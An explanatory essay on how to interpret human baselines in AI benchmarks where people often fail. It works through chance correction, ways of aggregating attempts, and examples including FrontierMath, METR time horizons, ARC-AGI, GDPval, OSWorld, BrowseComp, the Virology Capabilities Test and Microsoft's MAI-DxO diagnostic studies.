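# Interpreting human baselines on tasks where people often fail

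## What is a human baseline, and whose performance does it record?

Developers measure AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score of 70% means little by itself, so researchers often have people attempt the same tasks and report their score beside the model's. The people's score is called the human baseline, and claims that a system is "human-level" or "superhuman" rest on it. It is fairly easy to interpret when people get nearly everything right, but much harder when they often fail. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), for example, people played a shopping assistant and picked out the product that a simulated customer wanted in 48% of sessions. A model scoring 60% would have beaten them, but it is unclear what that would have shown.

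### The terms

A *human baseline* is the measured score of a stated group of people on a task, under stated conditions. Changing the conditions can change the baseline a lot, even for the same questions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 100 people online, using 960 questions about images from ten existing benchmarks. Participants got 66.9% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked.

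A *reference answer* is the answer an evaluation counts as correct. Somebody has to write it, and it can be wrong. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

*Chance level* is the expected score from random guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Kang and colleagues compared two versions of 192 of their questions, one with two options and one with the original two to five. People who read the question first and took their time scored 73.6% on the two-option version and 57.8% on the original, where chance was about 25%. If people either know an answer or guess blindly, the share they know is (score − chance) / (1 − chance), or 47% on the two-option version and 44% on the original. On that assumption, most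 of the 16-point drop comes from fewer lucky guesses.

*Agreement* is how often people give the same answer. Researchers often correct it for chance with a statistic called kappa, (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Two people who agree on 80% of yes-or-no items, when they would agree on 50% by flipping coins, have a kappa of 0.6. High agreement does not guarantee a high score. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) gave 25 conference participants pairs of sentences from a language-understanding benchmark and asked whether a word had the same meaning in both. For one pair containing "picture", 18 people said yes, but the benchmark's reference answer was no, so the majority was wrong by that standard.

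A *human ceiling* is a human baseline treated as the highest possible score, though it need not be. Kang and colleagues tested 20 models, and each correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions on which the majority answer of unhurried participants was wrong.

*Superhuman* means only that a model scored above a stated human baseline. With the same answers, 13 of those 20 models were superhuman when compared with people who had glimpsed the image, and six were when compared with people who had read the question first and taken their time.

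### What people use a baseline for

Readers most often use a human baseline to put a model's score in context. If a model scores 75% and people score 81%, the reader learns roughly where the model stands. Developers can also use the baseline as a target and call a task solved when a model reaches it. The baseline can help check the task itself too, because if attentive people cannot reach the reference answers, the questions or the answers may be flawed.

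These uses call for different people and different conditions. To check that a task is solvable, a handful of careful people with unlimited time will do, and their best score is the one that matters. Comparing a model with people requires human scores obtained under conditions similar to the model's. A baseline collected for one purpose can mislead readers who use it for another. V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, has a published human score of 98.95%. When Kang and colleagues gave people a sample of its questions on a fixed-size display without zoom, they scored 60.6% at best, even though the choices had been cut to two. A model scoring 80% would be far above that result but far below the published score, which Kang and colleagues point out was meant only to show that the task could be done.

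### One set of attempts, several baselines

Even when the people and conditions are fixed, researchers must choose how to combine many attempts into one number. Suppose three people attempt each question, each has the same probability p of being right, and their successes are independent. The average person scores p. A majority vote, which needs at least two correct answers, scores 3p² − 2p³. The share of questions that at least one person solves is 1 − (1 − p)³. With p at 80%, the three figures are 80%, 90% and 99%. With p at 40%, they are 40%, 35% and 78%. Voting raises the score of a group that usually succeeds and lowers the score of one that usually fails, so the choice of summary matters most on tasks where human scores are low.

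An expert baseline records the performance of experts, and a "best person" baseline keeps only the top scorer's. A baseline can also combine the best attempts of different people. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing research experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt on each as the expert baseline, so any single expert may not have performed at that level across the tasks.

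The summaries can differ widely, as they do on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT with about forty participants, who were either exceptional mathematics undergraduates or subject experts. They worked in eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Teams could use the internet and write code but could not use generative AI, and the top three won cash prizes. Epoch AI compared the teams with o4-mini-medium, the best system on the benchmark at that time, which solved five problems.

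| Baseline | People | o4-mini-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% |
| Top of the teams' usual range | 26% | 22% |
| Solved by at least one team | 35% | 22% |
| Average team, reweighted to the full benchmark | about 30% | about 37% |
| Solved by at least one team, reweighted | 52% | about 37% |

The model was superhuman compared with the average team, which it beat by less than one problem, but not compared with the strongest teams or the pooled score.

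The pooled score is lower than the average would suggest. If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, we would expect at least one team to solve 1 − 0.81⁸, or 81%, of them. In fact, at least one team solved only eight problems, or 35%. The teams' scores add up to about 35 correct answers, an average of more than four for each of those eight problems, and no team solved any of the other fifteen. The 19% is therefore an average over two very different groups of problems and is not typical of either. Epoch AI gives no score for a majority vote, but it could be at most 30%, because a correct majority needs five of the eight teams and 35 correct answers are enough for only seven problems.

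Epoch AI considers the average too low as a baseline because none of the eight teams had experts in all four advanced subjects. It considers the pooled score, which counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, too high because people got several attempts at each problem and the model got one. Its own estimate for the competition problems is 20–30%. Models also gain from repeated attempts. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the share of problems solved rose from 29% with one try to 43% when any of eight tries could count, and to 46% with 32. It is fairer to compare the pooled human score with a model's score over eight tries, though the match is inexact because eight runs of one model don't differ in education as eight teams do.

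The last two rows of the table give estimates for the whole benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but 40% of FrontierMath, so Epoch AI reweighted the scores by difficulty. It doubts that the adjustment works, and with good reason, since the same weights imply a score of about 37% for o4-mini-medium, which had scored 19% when Epoch AI ran it on the full benchmark.

Time may matter as much as any of this. The schedule allowed each team less than 12 minutes per problem, or just under an hour per problem if the members split the problems between them. According to Epoch AI, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. The competition recorded how much strong mathematicians can do in an afternoon, often outside their own speciality. Models have since scored well above this range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%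 for that model on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. The competition drew only on Tiers 1 to 3, so it provides no human baseline for that result.

### Which people

"Human performance" could refer to almost anyone's performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Participants would get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. The evaluator would then report what percentage of the sample the system outperforms, so no one person has to represent everybody. A system above the median matches at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile matches nearly all of it. Beating the sample's top scorer would be a somewhat stronger test, but the uncertainty around a maximum is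 hard to quantify.

Such a ranking requires each person to attempt enough items to have a meaningful individual score. Dai and colleagues gave each participant one session, so their 48% is a rate across people and cannot show how a good human assistant differs from a poor one.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object to comparisons with a "human average" because the average depends on who was easy to recruit, often students or crowdworkers from rich Western countries. They would grade each item by the share p of the world's population that could solve it, setting its level at −log(p). In base 10, for example, an item that one person in a hundred can solve is at level 2. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so they use a language model to extrapolate from the results of existing tests, such as the international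 school assessment PISA. The resulting figures may be useful estimates, but they are not human baselines in the sense defined above because no group of people produced them.

A representative sample is also the wrong sample for some questions. Judging whether a system could replace a specialist requires a baseline from specialists. Romero and colleagues put the average for domain experts at only about 70% on the PhD-level science questions of GPQA Diamond.

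### How well published baselines hold up

Declerck and colleagues criticized human baselines in general in 2023, when language models had overtaken the human scores on several popular tests of language understanding. The best systems beat people on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, but on seven of the ten, people had answered only part of the test set. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they had answered 100 of the 3,245 questions.

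A random sample of 100 questions gives a noisy score but doesn't favor humans or systems. The human score on BoolQ was 89%, with a 95% margin of error of about six points each way. The best of the five top systems beat the human score by 3.4 points, which is within that margin.

Other faults do bias results in one direction. SuperGLUE scored people by majority vote on most tasks, but used the average of individual scores on the word-meaning task. SQuAD1.1, a reading test, compared one worker's answer with other workers' answers, which probably understated what people could do. Reported pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have led to low effort, though they did not test this experimentally.

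The most damaging examples from Declerck and colleagues concern the reference answers. One BoolQ item asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage calls shower gel a "perfectly acceptable substitute" for shampoo, but the reference answer is "true". A person who reads the passage carefully will be marked wrong, while a system trained on thousands of items from the same source can pick up regularities in such answers. This kind of error can produce a superhuman score without superhuman reading. Declerck and colleagues consider the comparisons too poor to show whether people or systems were ahead.

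Two years later, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, followed up this complaint with a systematic review of 115 human baselines. They assessed each one against a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines, which they based on measurement theory and the literature on AI evaluation. They judged existing methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly. Romero and colleagues, who include Kevin Wei, list the main faults as small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty.

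Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced visual question answering benchmarks. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people produced it. Only one paper stated a time limit for its participants, and only one stated the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues say that some of these studies may have been careful, but readers cannot tell from the papers. In the *HumanVQA* experiment, viewing conditions alone changed human accuracy by 14 points, which is enough to reverse many of the comparisons readers might draw from such papers.

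Reporting standards have begun to call for the missing details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for chemical and biological evaluations in AI developers' model reports, calls for the number of people tested, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and what resources they had. The report must also briefly justify the human figure if it is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's. For example, a developer who compared a model's result on one attempt with whether at least one human team solved the task would have to explain why.

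## How do evaluations of AI agents turn imperfect human performance into a target?

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. People who attempt the same tasks often fail, so an evaluator who wants a human target must decide how to treat the failures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, leaves them out and measures how long the successful attempts took. ARC-AGI keeps only the puzzles that at least two people solved. In OpenAI's GDPval, graders compare the model's work with an expert's, so nobody fails outright. OSWorld, a test of computer use, includes the failures in the average human score it reports.

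### Timing the people who succeed

METR's *time horizon* expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the longer tasks, and rated each task by how long the successful people took. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

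p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's rating in human time and p is the model's chance of success. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The fit gives each model a slope β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and a horizon h, the value of t at which p is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a successful person two hours, though the model itself usually works much faster.

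The human testers often failed, mainly on the longer tasks. On very short tasks, which take seconds, METR's own staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. On the longer ones, testers succeeded 286 times, out of 558 attempts according to the main text and 454 according to the appendix, so their success rate was either 51% or 63%.

Kwa and colleagues left the failed attempts out of the ratings for two reasons. They had too few attempts to estimate how the chance of success on each task grows with time, and they thought many failures had little to do with difficulty. Some testers lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason. The pay scheme rewarded success and speed, so a tester stuck on a hard task could earn more by guessing quickly and moving to an easier one.

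Dropping failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people attempt a task. Three finish, in one, two and four hours, and two give up after eight hours. METR rates the task at the geometric mean of the successful times, (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3), or two hours. The two who gave up would have needed more than eight hours each, if they could have finished at all. Counting them as eight still raises the rating to (1 × 2 × 4 × 8 × 8)^(1/5), or about three and a half hours. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks like this one gets a two-hour horizon, when its horizon should arguably be longer. People who quit after ten minutes would change the rating much less, because their attempts show only that the task takes more than ten minutes.

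Leaving out failed human attempts therefore makes the target harder for models. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the bias to be worst on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. How much it matters depends on why people failed. Excluding the failures is reasonable if people were bored or thinking about their next payment, but the failures belong in the rating if the task required a lucky guess, because a model faces the same obstacle.

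For 21 of the 97 tasks from HCAST, the largest source of the longer tasks, researchers had no successful timed attempt to use, so they estimated the time from test runs and similar tasks. People testing RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, had eight hours to score as highly as they could. METR therefore rated every problem at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, which many of those people did not reach.

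#### What happens if the failures count

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human testers, using the same method as for the models. It was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid the testers for up to eight hours per task. The best model in the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, which is far below eight hours but fairly close to the testers' horizon. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5 hours artificially low because of the pay scheme, and warn against comparing it directly with the models' horizons.

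*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an independent critique, proposes comparing models with the success rate people achieved instead of a fixed 50%. If people succeed on 40% of four-hour tasks and a model succeeds on 45%, the model is ahead of them by this measure, even though its 50% horizon is under four hours. The comparison is fairer in one respect because it counts human failures as well as the model's. But it is also affected by any problems with the testers' motivation, so a model could look good because contractors gave up early.

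In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that analysts could treat a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours, which would lengthen the ratings. METR also estimates that using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would have an effect of about 25%. An outside analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), included the failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that this raised models' horizons by 28–47%.

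Other corrections lower models' measured horizons. METR (2026) reported in March that a mistake in its curve fitting had inflated recent models' horizons by making the curves too shallow. It also examined noise in the human times, where about 80% of successful human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks rated longest are likely to include many overestimates, which inflates the strongest models' horizons.

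| Change to the method | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts | up 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Fix the curve-fitting mistake | down by up to 20% | METR |
| Cap task ratings at eight hours | down 10–15% | METR |
| Correct for noise in task ratings | down about 30%, with 0–60% plausible | METR |

METR has adopted only the curve-fitting fix. The effects overlap, so they shouldn't be added together, and it is hard to tell even whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

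The growth trend is more robust. If every task rating is too low by the same factor, every model's horizon is too low by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, and there is reason to suspect one because people fail more on long tasks and METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest testers. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned tasks this way without more data from METR.

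#### Who the testers were, and the latest version

Even when it is measured perfectly, the time a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues took a few real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared outside contractors with the staff who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix, for example, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Models' success rates on these issues were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours; someone who already knows the project would need less time.

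The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

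METR enlarged its task set in January 2026 and found that the new estimates for 14 models mostly lay within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). By then, few tasks were left that the models could not do. Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long tasks are scarce and that the human times for them are more often guesses. From May, METR labelled any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

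The latest version came out in November with a report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which says that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. On one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. On another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. For very long tasks, the human target is increasingly an estimate of what people would do, because timing enough people is slow and expensive.

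### Keeping the tasks that people solved

ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2025, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 members of the public, and its evaluation sets include only puzzles that at least two people solved within two tries. It published two human scores, 100% for the panel and 60% for the average test-taker.

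Both can be true of the same puzzles. Suppose ten people try five puzzles, and six of the ten solve each one. The average score is 60%, but the panel scores 100% because every puzzle has at least two solvers, even though nobody may have solved all five. The 100% is a pooled baseline, like the share of FrontierMath problems that at least one team solved, but the foundation had already removed every puzzle that would have lowered it, so it could only be 100%.

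The ARC filter is also lenient, because it requires only two people to solve a puzzle. If nine people try a puzzle that only one person in five can solve, the chance that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.8⁹ − 9 × 0.2 × 0.8⁸, or 56%, so the puzzle would probably stay in the set and count as one that humans can do. METR used a stricter rule for its shortest tasks and dropped any that more than one tester had failed.

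If two people solve each puzzle in a test, that shows the puzzles can be solved, but it doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, which was above the average test-taker's score but well below the human panel's 100%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as reach it. At launch, the foundation set the human baseline for each level as the number of actions taken by the second-most efficient first-time player. It divided that number by the model's action count and squared the result to get the model's score. A model that finished a level in twice as many actions as the baseline scored 25%, and one that took ten times as many scored 1%.

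The foundation again described people as scoring 100%, while the leading models of the time, now several generations old, scored below 1%. But most people would also score below 100% under the scoring rule. An ordinary player who finished every level but took twice as many actions as the reference player would get 25%. Part of the gap between 1% and 100% is therefore the difference between an ordinary player and a very efficient one, which the headline comparison omits.

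### Comparing finished work blind

Unlike a puzzle, a legal memo or a sales presentation has no single right answer. GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work and completed each one. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the expert's version with a model's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie.

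If graders compared a model's work with an expert's and the two were equally good, each would win half the time. A 50% win rate therefore means the model did as well as the experts overall, not that it failed half of its tasks. Nearly all of its work could be usable, or nearly all of it poor, depending on how good the experts' work was.

OpenAI's headline figure counts wins and ties together, so at parity it is above 50% when there are any ties. If 10% of comparisons are ties, two equal competitors each win 45%, and the headline figure for either is 55%. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original results, won or tied 47.6% of the time, which was below parity however ties are counted. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

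When an expert does a bad job on a GDPval task, the work is easier for a model to beat, rather than being counted as a failure. If the expert overlooked part of the brief, the model gets credit for a win that a more careful expert would have prevented, and readers can't tell from the win rate alone whether this happened or the model did excellent work. The briefs are fairly detailed, although researchers have since reused GDPval tasks with underspecified requests.

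The graders were imperfect too, agreeing with each other about 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that one version is always truly better and that each grader independently identifies it with probability q, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. So q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71, which makes q about 82%. An AI model whose work was better than the expert's every time would then win only 82% of comparisons, and one that was better on 80% of tasks would win 69%. Grader error therefore pulls scores towards 50%, which makes leads and deficits look smaller but leaves a score of 50% unchanged. In practice, some of the disagreement surely reflects differences in taste, in which case there may be no truly better version.

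### Drawing the average on a chart

OSWorld uses the simplest procedure of the four. Xie and colleagues released it in 2024 with 369 tasks on ordinary computers, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. A script checks the state of the computer at the end of each task. Computer science students, who had not practised with the software, completed 72.36% of the tasks, and this figure became the human baseline on charts of model progress. The best model at the time completed about 12%.

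Every human failure lowers the baseline, whether a student didn't know where to find a menu in an application or a faulty checking script rejected correct work. The baseline is a reasonable estimate of how such students do when they first encounter the tasks. It is a poor estimate of what an experienced office worker would score, and a worse estimate of the highest possible score.

AI systems passed the human score of 72.4% around the start of 2026, and in March OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4. That difference is about ten of the 369 tasks. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of computer work, the human score alone has a margin of error of nearly five points each way.

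The two scores also come from different versions of the benchmark. The students attempted the original, while GPT-5.4 was tested on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version released in July 2025. The benchmark's maintainers produced it after going through some 300 reported problems, including websites that had changed, ambiguous instructions and scripts that rejected valid solutions. Some of the failures behind the students' 72% may have come from faults that were absent from the version GPT-5.4 was tested on.

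*What does OSWorld tell us about AI's ability to use computers?* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors. If nobody could pass those tasks by following the instructions, the students, who passed 72% of all tasks, would have passed 80% of the sound ones. Epoch AI also found that about 15% of the tasks needed only a command line, and that a model could replace much of the clicking in another 30% by writing code. A student working through menus and a model writing a script may reach the same final state, but comparing their results then shows little about which is better at using a graphical interface.

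### Testing people and models together

All four procedures compare a model working alone with people working alone, except that some of METR's RE-Bench testers had access to AI tools. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) object to this comparison and propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly and the evaluator scores the result. They argue that developers build what benchmarks reward, so benchmarks that reward beating people who work alone will tend to produce systems that replace them. Joint tests would reward systems that people can understand and use well.

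Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, stressing abilities that solo tests don't measure, such as asking a colleague a useful question. One of their suggestions is to compare four arrangements on real software issues: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working together live, and the two taking turns. In such a test, tasks that people usually fail alone are useful for finding out whether the AI helps, and nobody has to decide what score would count as human level.

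But many questions about AI systems concern what they do without a person beside them. METR prioritises evaluations that inform judgements about the risks of autonomous AI, and for those a team's score could mislead, because a person might do a step that the model can't. Kulveit and colleagues accept that solo tests remain necessary, and use self-driving cars as their example. I think there is a good case for adding team tests, but only a weak one for abandoning solo tests.

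Team tests are slow and costly to run, and they also depend on imperfect people. A team's score depends on who is in it, how much they were paid and how practised they are with AI, so a low score may be the person's fault. Random assignment helps with this problem. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the models were assigned at random, differences in skill should even out between the groups when enough people take part, and the comparison requires no assumption about how good a person ought to be.

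## Why do people fail a task, and does a score below 50% mean anything in itself?

On most tasks, a score below 50% has no special meaning. METR's choice of a 50% success rate for its time horizons, for instance, is a convention. A score of 48% looks like failure because it would be one on a yes-or-no test, where guessing scores 50% on average. In a head-to-head comparison like GDPval's, 50% means the two sides are equal. A majority vote also does worse than the average voter when voters score below 50%.

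### Correcting for chance

The formula used earlier to discount lucky guesses, (score − chance) / (1 − chance), also puts tasks with different chance levels on one scale. Random guessing gives 0, a perfect score gives 1, and a negative result means people did worse than guessing.

In the shopping study by Dai and colleagues, people chose among 15 products, so the chance level was about 6.7%. Corrected for chance, their score of 48% becomes (0.48 − 0.067) / (1 − 0.067), or about 0.44. A score of 45% on a task with two options becomes (0.45 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or −0.10. Although the raw scores are only three points apart, the 48% is far better than guessing and the 45% is no better.

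The correction can also reverse a ranking. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, had people answer questions from existing benchmarks. Their answers matched the reference answers 73% of the time on a test of spotting irony with two options per question, and 68% on a test about social situations with three. After correction, the irony score is 0.46 and the social score is 0.52.

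The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly, but often they have partial knowledge. A shopper who rules out 13 of the 15 products and picks at random between the last two will be right half the time, which gives a corrected score of 0.46 even though the shopper never knew the answer. So it is safer to read 0.44 as "much better than guessing" than as the share of sessions in which people knew what the customer wanted.

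The table applies the correction to five tasks on which people scored below 50%.

| Task | Human score | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an obscure fact online | 25% | about 0% | 0.25 |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 22% | below 7% | about 0.2 |
| Diagnosing very hard medical cases | 20% | about 0% | 0.20 |
| Judging whether a remark is supportive | 45% | 50% | −0.10 |
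| Predicting which research idea works better | 49% | 50% | −0.02 |

The only two tasks on which people showed no sign of beating chance are the two with the highest raw scores. People also failed these five tasks for different reasons, so a model outscoring them means something different on each task.

### Running out of time or patience

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are on the open web but hard to find. According to *AgentFugue* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, each question requires several linked searches, evidence from more than one document, and a check before the solver gives a short answer.

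The question writers started with a fact and wrote a question that describes it through obscure clues. For example, a question might describe a novel by its author's first job, the town where its publisher started and the number of chapters. Thousands of novels are candidates, but a reader given the right title can confirm it in minutes.

OpenAI had people from the same pool of writers attempt 1,255 of the questions, never their own, without help from AI. They could give up after two hours, and did so on 71% of the questions. They found an answer to the other 29%, and about 86% of those answers matched the reference answer. Overall, they were right on about 25% of the questions.

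An educated adult can understand a typical BrowseComp question, so most of these failures probably come from the length of the search. People would presumably have scored higher with a whole day for each question. The score was also low partly by design, because OpenAI had told the writers to produce questions that another person couldn't solve within ten minutes.

The mismatched answers are a smaller problem with a different cause. Working backwards from the reference answer guarantees that it fits the clues, but another answer might fit them too, so some of the people whose answers didn't match may have been correct.

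OpenAI's Deep Research agent scored 51.5% when the benchmark came out, and Anthropic reported 84% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An agent can open hundreds of pages without getting bored, which is useful to anyone who needs a fact found, but that doesn't mean it reads or reasons better than the people who gave up. Because the answers are easy to check, people can verify what the agent finds, even on questions they would have abandoned.

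### Knowledge that few people have

More hours would probably help less on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in 2025. Its 322 questions concern problems in laboratory work with viruses. Much of the relevant knowledge is tacit; people pick it up at the bench and rarely write it down. Virologists wrote the questions, and other virologists reviewed them. Experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

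When specialists score only 22% on questions about their own field, the reference answers may be wrong or reflect the habits of one laboratory. Expert review doesn't rule this out. Mathematicians had reviewed FrontierMath's problems too, and many still contained errors.

The scoring rule accounts for some of the difficulty. Each question lists several statements, and the solver has to pick out every true one and no false ones. Suppose there are five statements and an expert judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The expert will get 0.74⁵, or 22%, of whole questions right. A model that judges 85% of statements correctly will get 44%. On these assumptions, an 11-point lead on single statements doubles the score on whole questions, and experts who score 22% still judge most statements correctly.

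o3's score is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that the reference answers are arbitrary. It matched 44% of them, while random guessing on five statements would get one question in 32 right. Even half of the reference answers could still be wrong, though, so the experts' low score is a good reason to audit the questions but not to dismiss the test.

If most of the reference answers are sound, o3 probably knew more than the typical specialist about the problems in the test. It had learned from papers across all of virology, while a specialist has worked in a few areas of it. The test covers advice about laboratory work, and a solver could do well on it without being able to do the work by hand.

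### Doctors without their reference books

Microsoft's studies of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, also involve rare expertise, but the test conditions made the task harder for the physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The solver reads two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplies the findings. Another model grades the diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, where four or more counts as correct.

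In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, for example, and another looks for evidence against the most likely one. Running on o3, the system diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at an average cost of about $2,400 per case, mostly for tests. A more expensive version reached 85.5%.

The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. They attempted the 56 most recent cases and averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. In Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) described the system's rate as more than four times that of experienced physicians.

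Grading errors probably don't explain the low score. Physicians regraded 56 of the human diagnoses and agreed closely with the automated grader, with a kappa of 0.87.

But the physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues sensibly banned these sources because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. Still, physicians look things up in ordinary practice, and the ban meant that they worked from memory.

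They also worked fast, spending an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They had no time limit but were asked to complete as many cases as they could. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer patients like these to a specialist. Nori and colleagues write that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of cases, and they leave open whether the fair comparison is with one physician or a hospital's whole team.

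A later version of the research appeared in *Science* in October 2026, and this time some physicians had reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results. A South Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the main figures for both groups of physicians.

| Study and conditions | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
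| 2025 preprint, no outside resources | 19.9% | up to 85.5% |
| 2026 paper, no reference materials | 22% | 83% |
| 2026 paper, with textbooks and internet search | 36% | 83% |
| 2026 paper, emergency admissions | 47% | 80% |

If the two groups in the 2026 paper were otherwise comparable, reference materials closed 14 of the 61 points between the physicians and the system. The system then scored 2.3 times as high as the physicians, down from 3.8 times. The ban on reference materials therefore explains less than a quarter of the original gap. Internet search also made it possible for physicians to find the published case, which the ban was meant to prevent. If any did, their group's 36% score is too high.

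The choice of physicians may explain more. The study tested internists and general practitioners, but 박 reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams handle cases this hard in real hospitals. Measuring the baseline with the right specialist for each case would address that objection.

Scores also depend on the kind of case. Nori and colleagues point out that the journal's cases are chosen for difficulty and that none of the patients turned out to be healthy. On the emergency admissions, the physicians scored higher than on the journal's cases, and the system scored slightly lower. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another study of emergency diagnosis with a much smaller gap, in which an OpenAI model that received patients' medical profiles and histories was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians.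 The two studies used different cases and scoring, so their results can't be compared directly, but they show that "four times better than doctors" is a poor summary of how AI compares with physicians.

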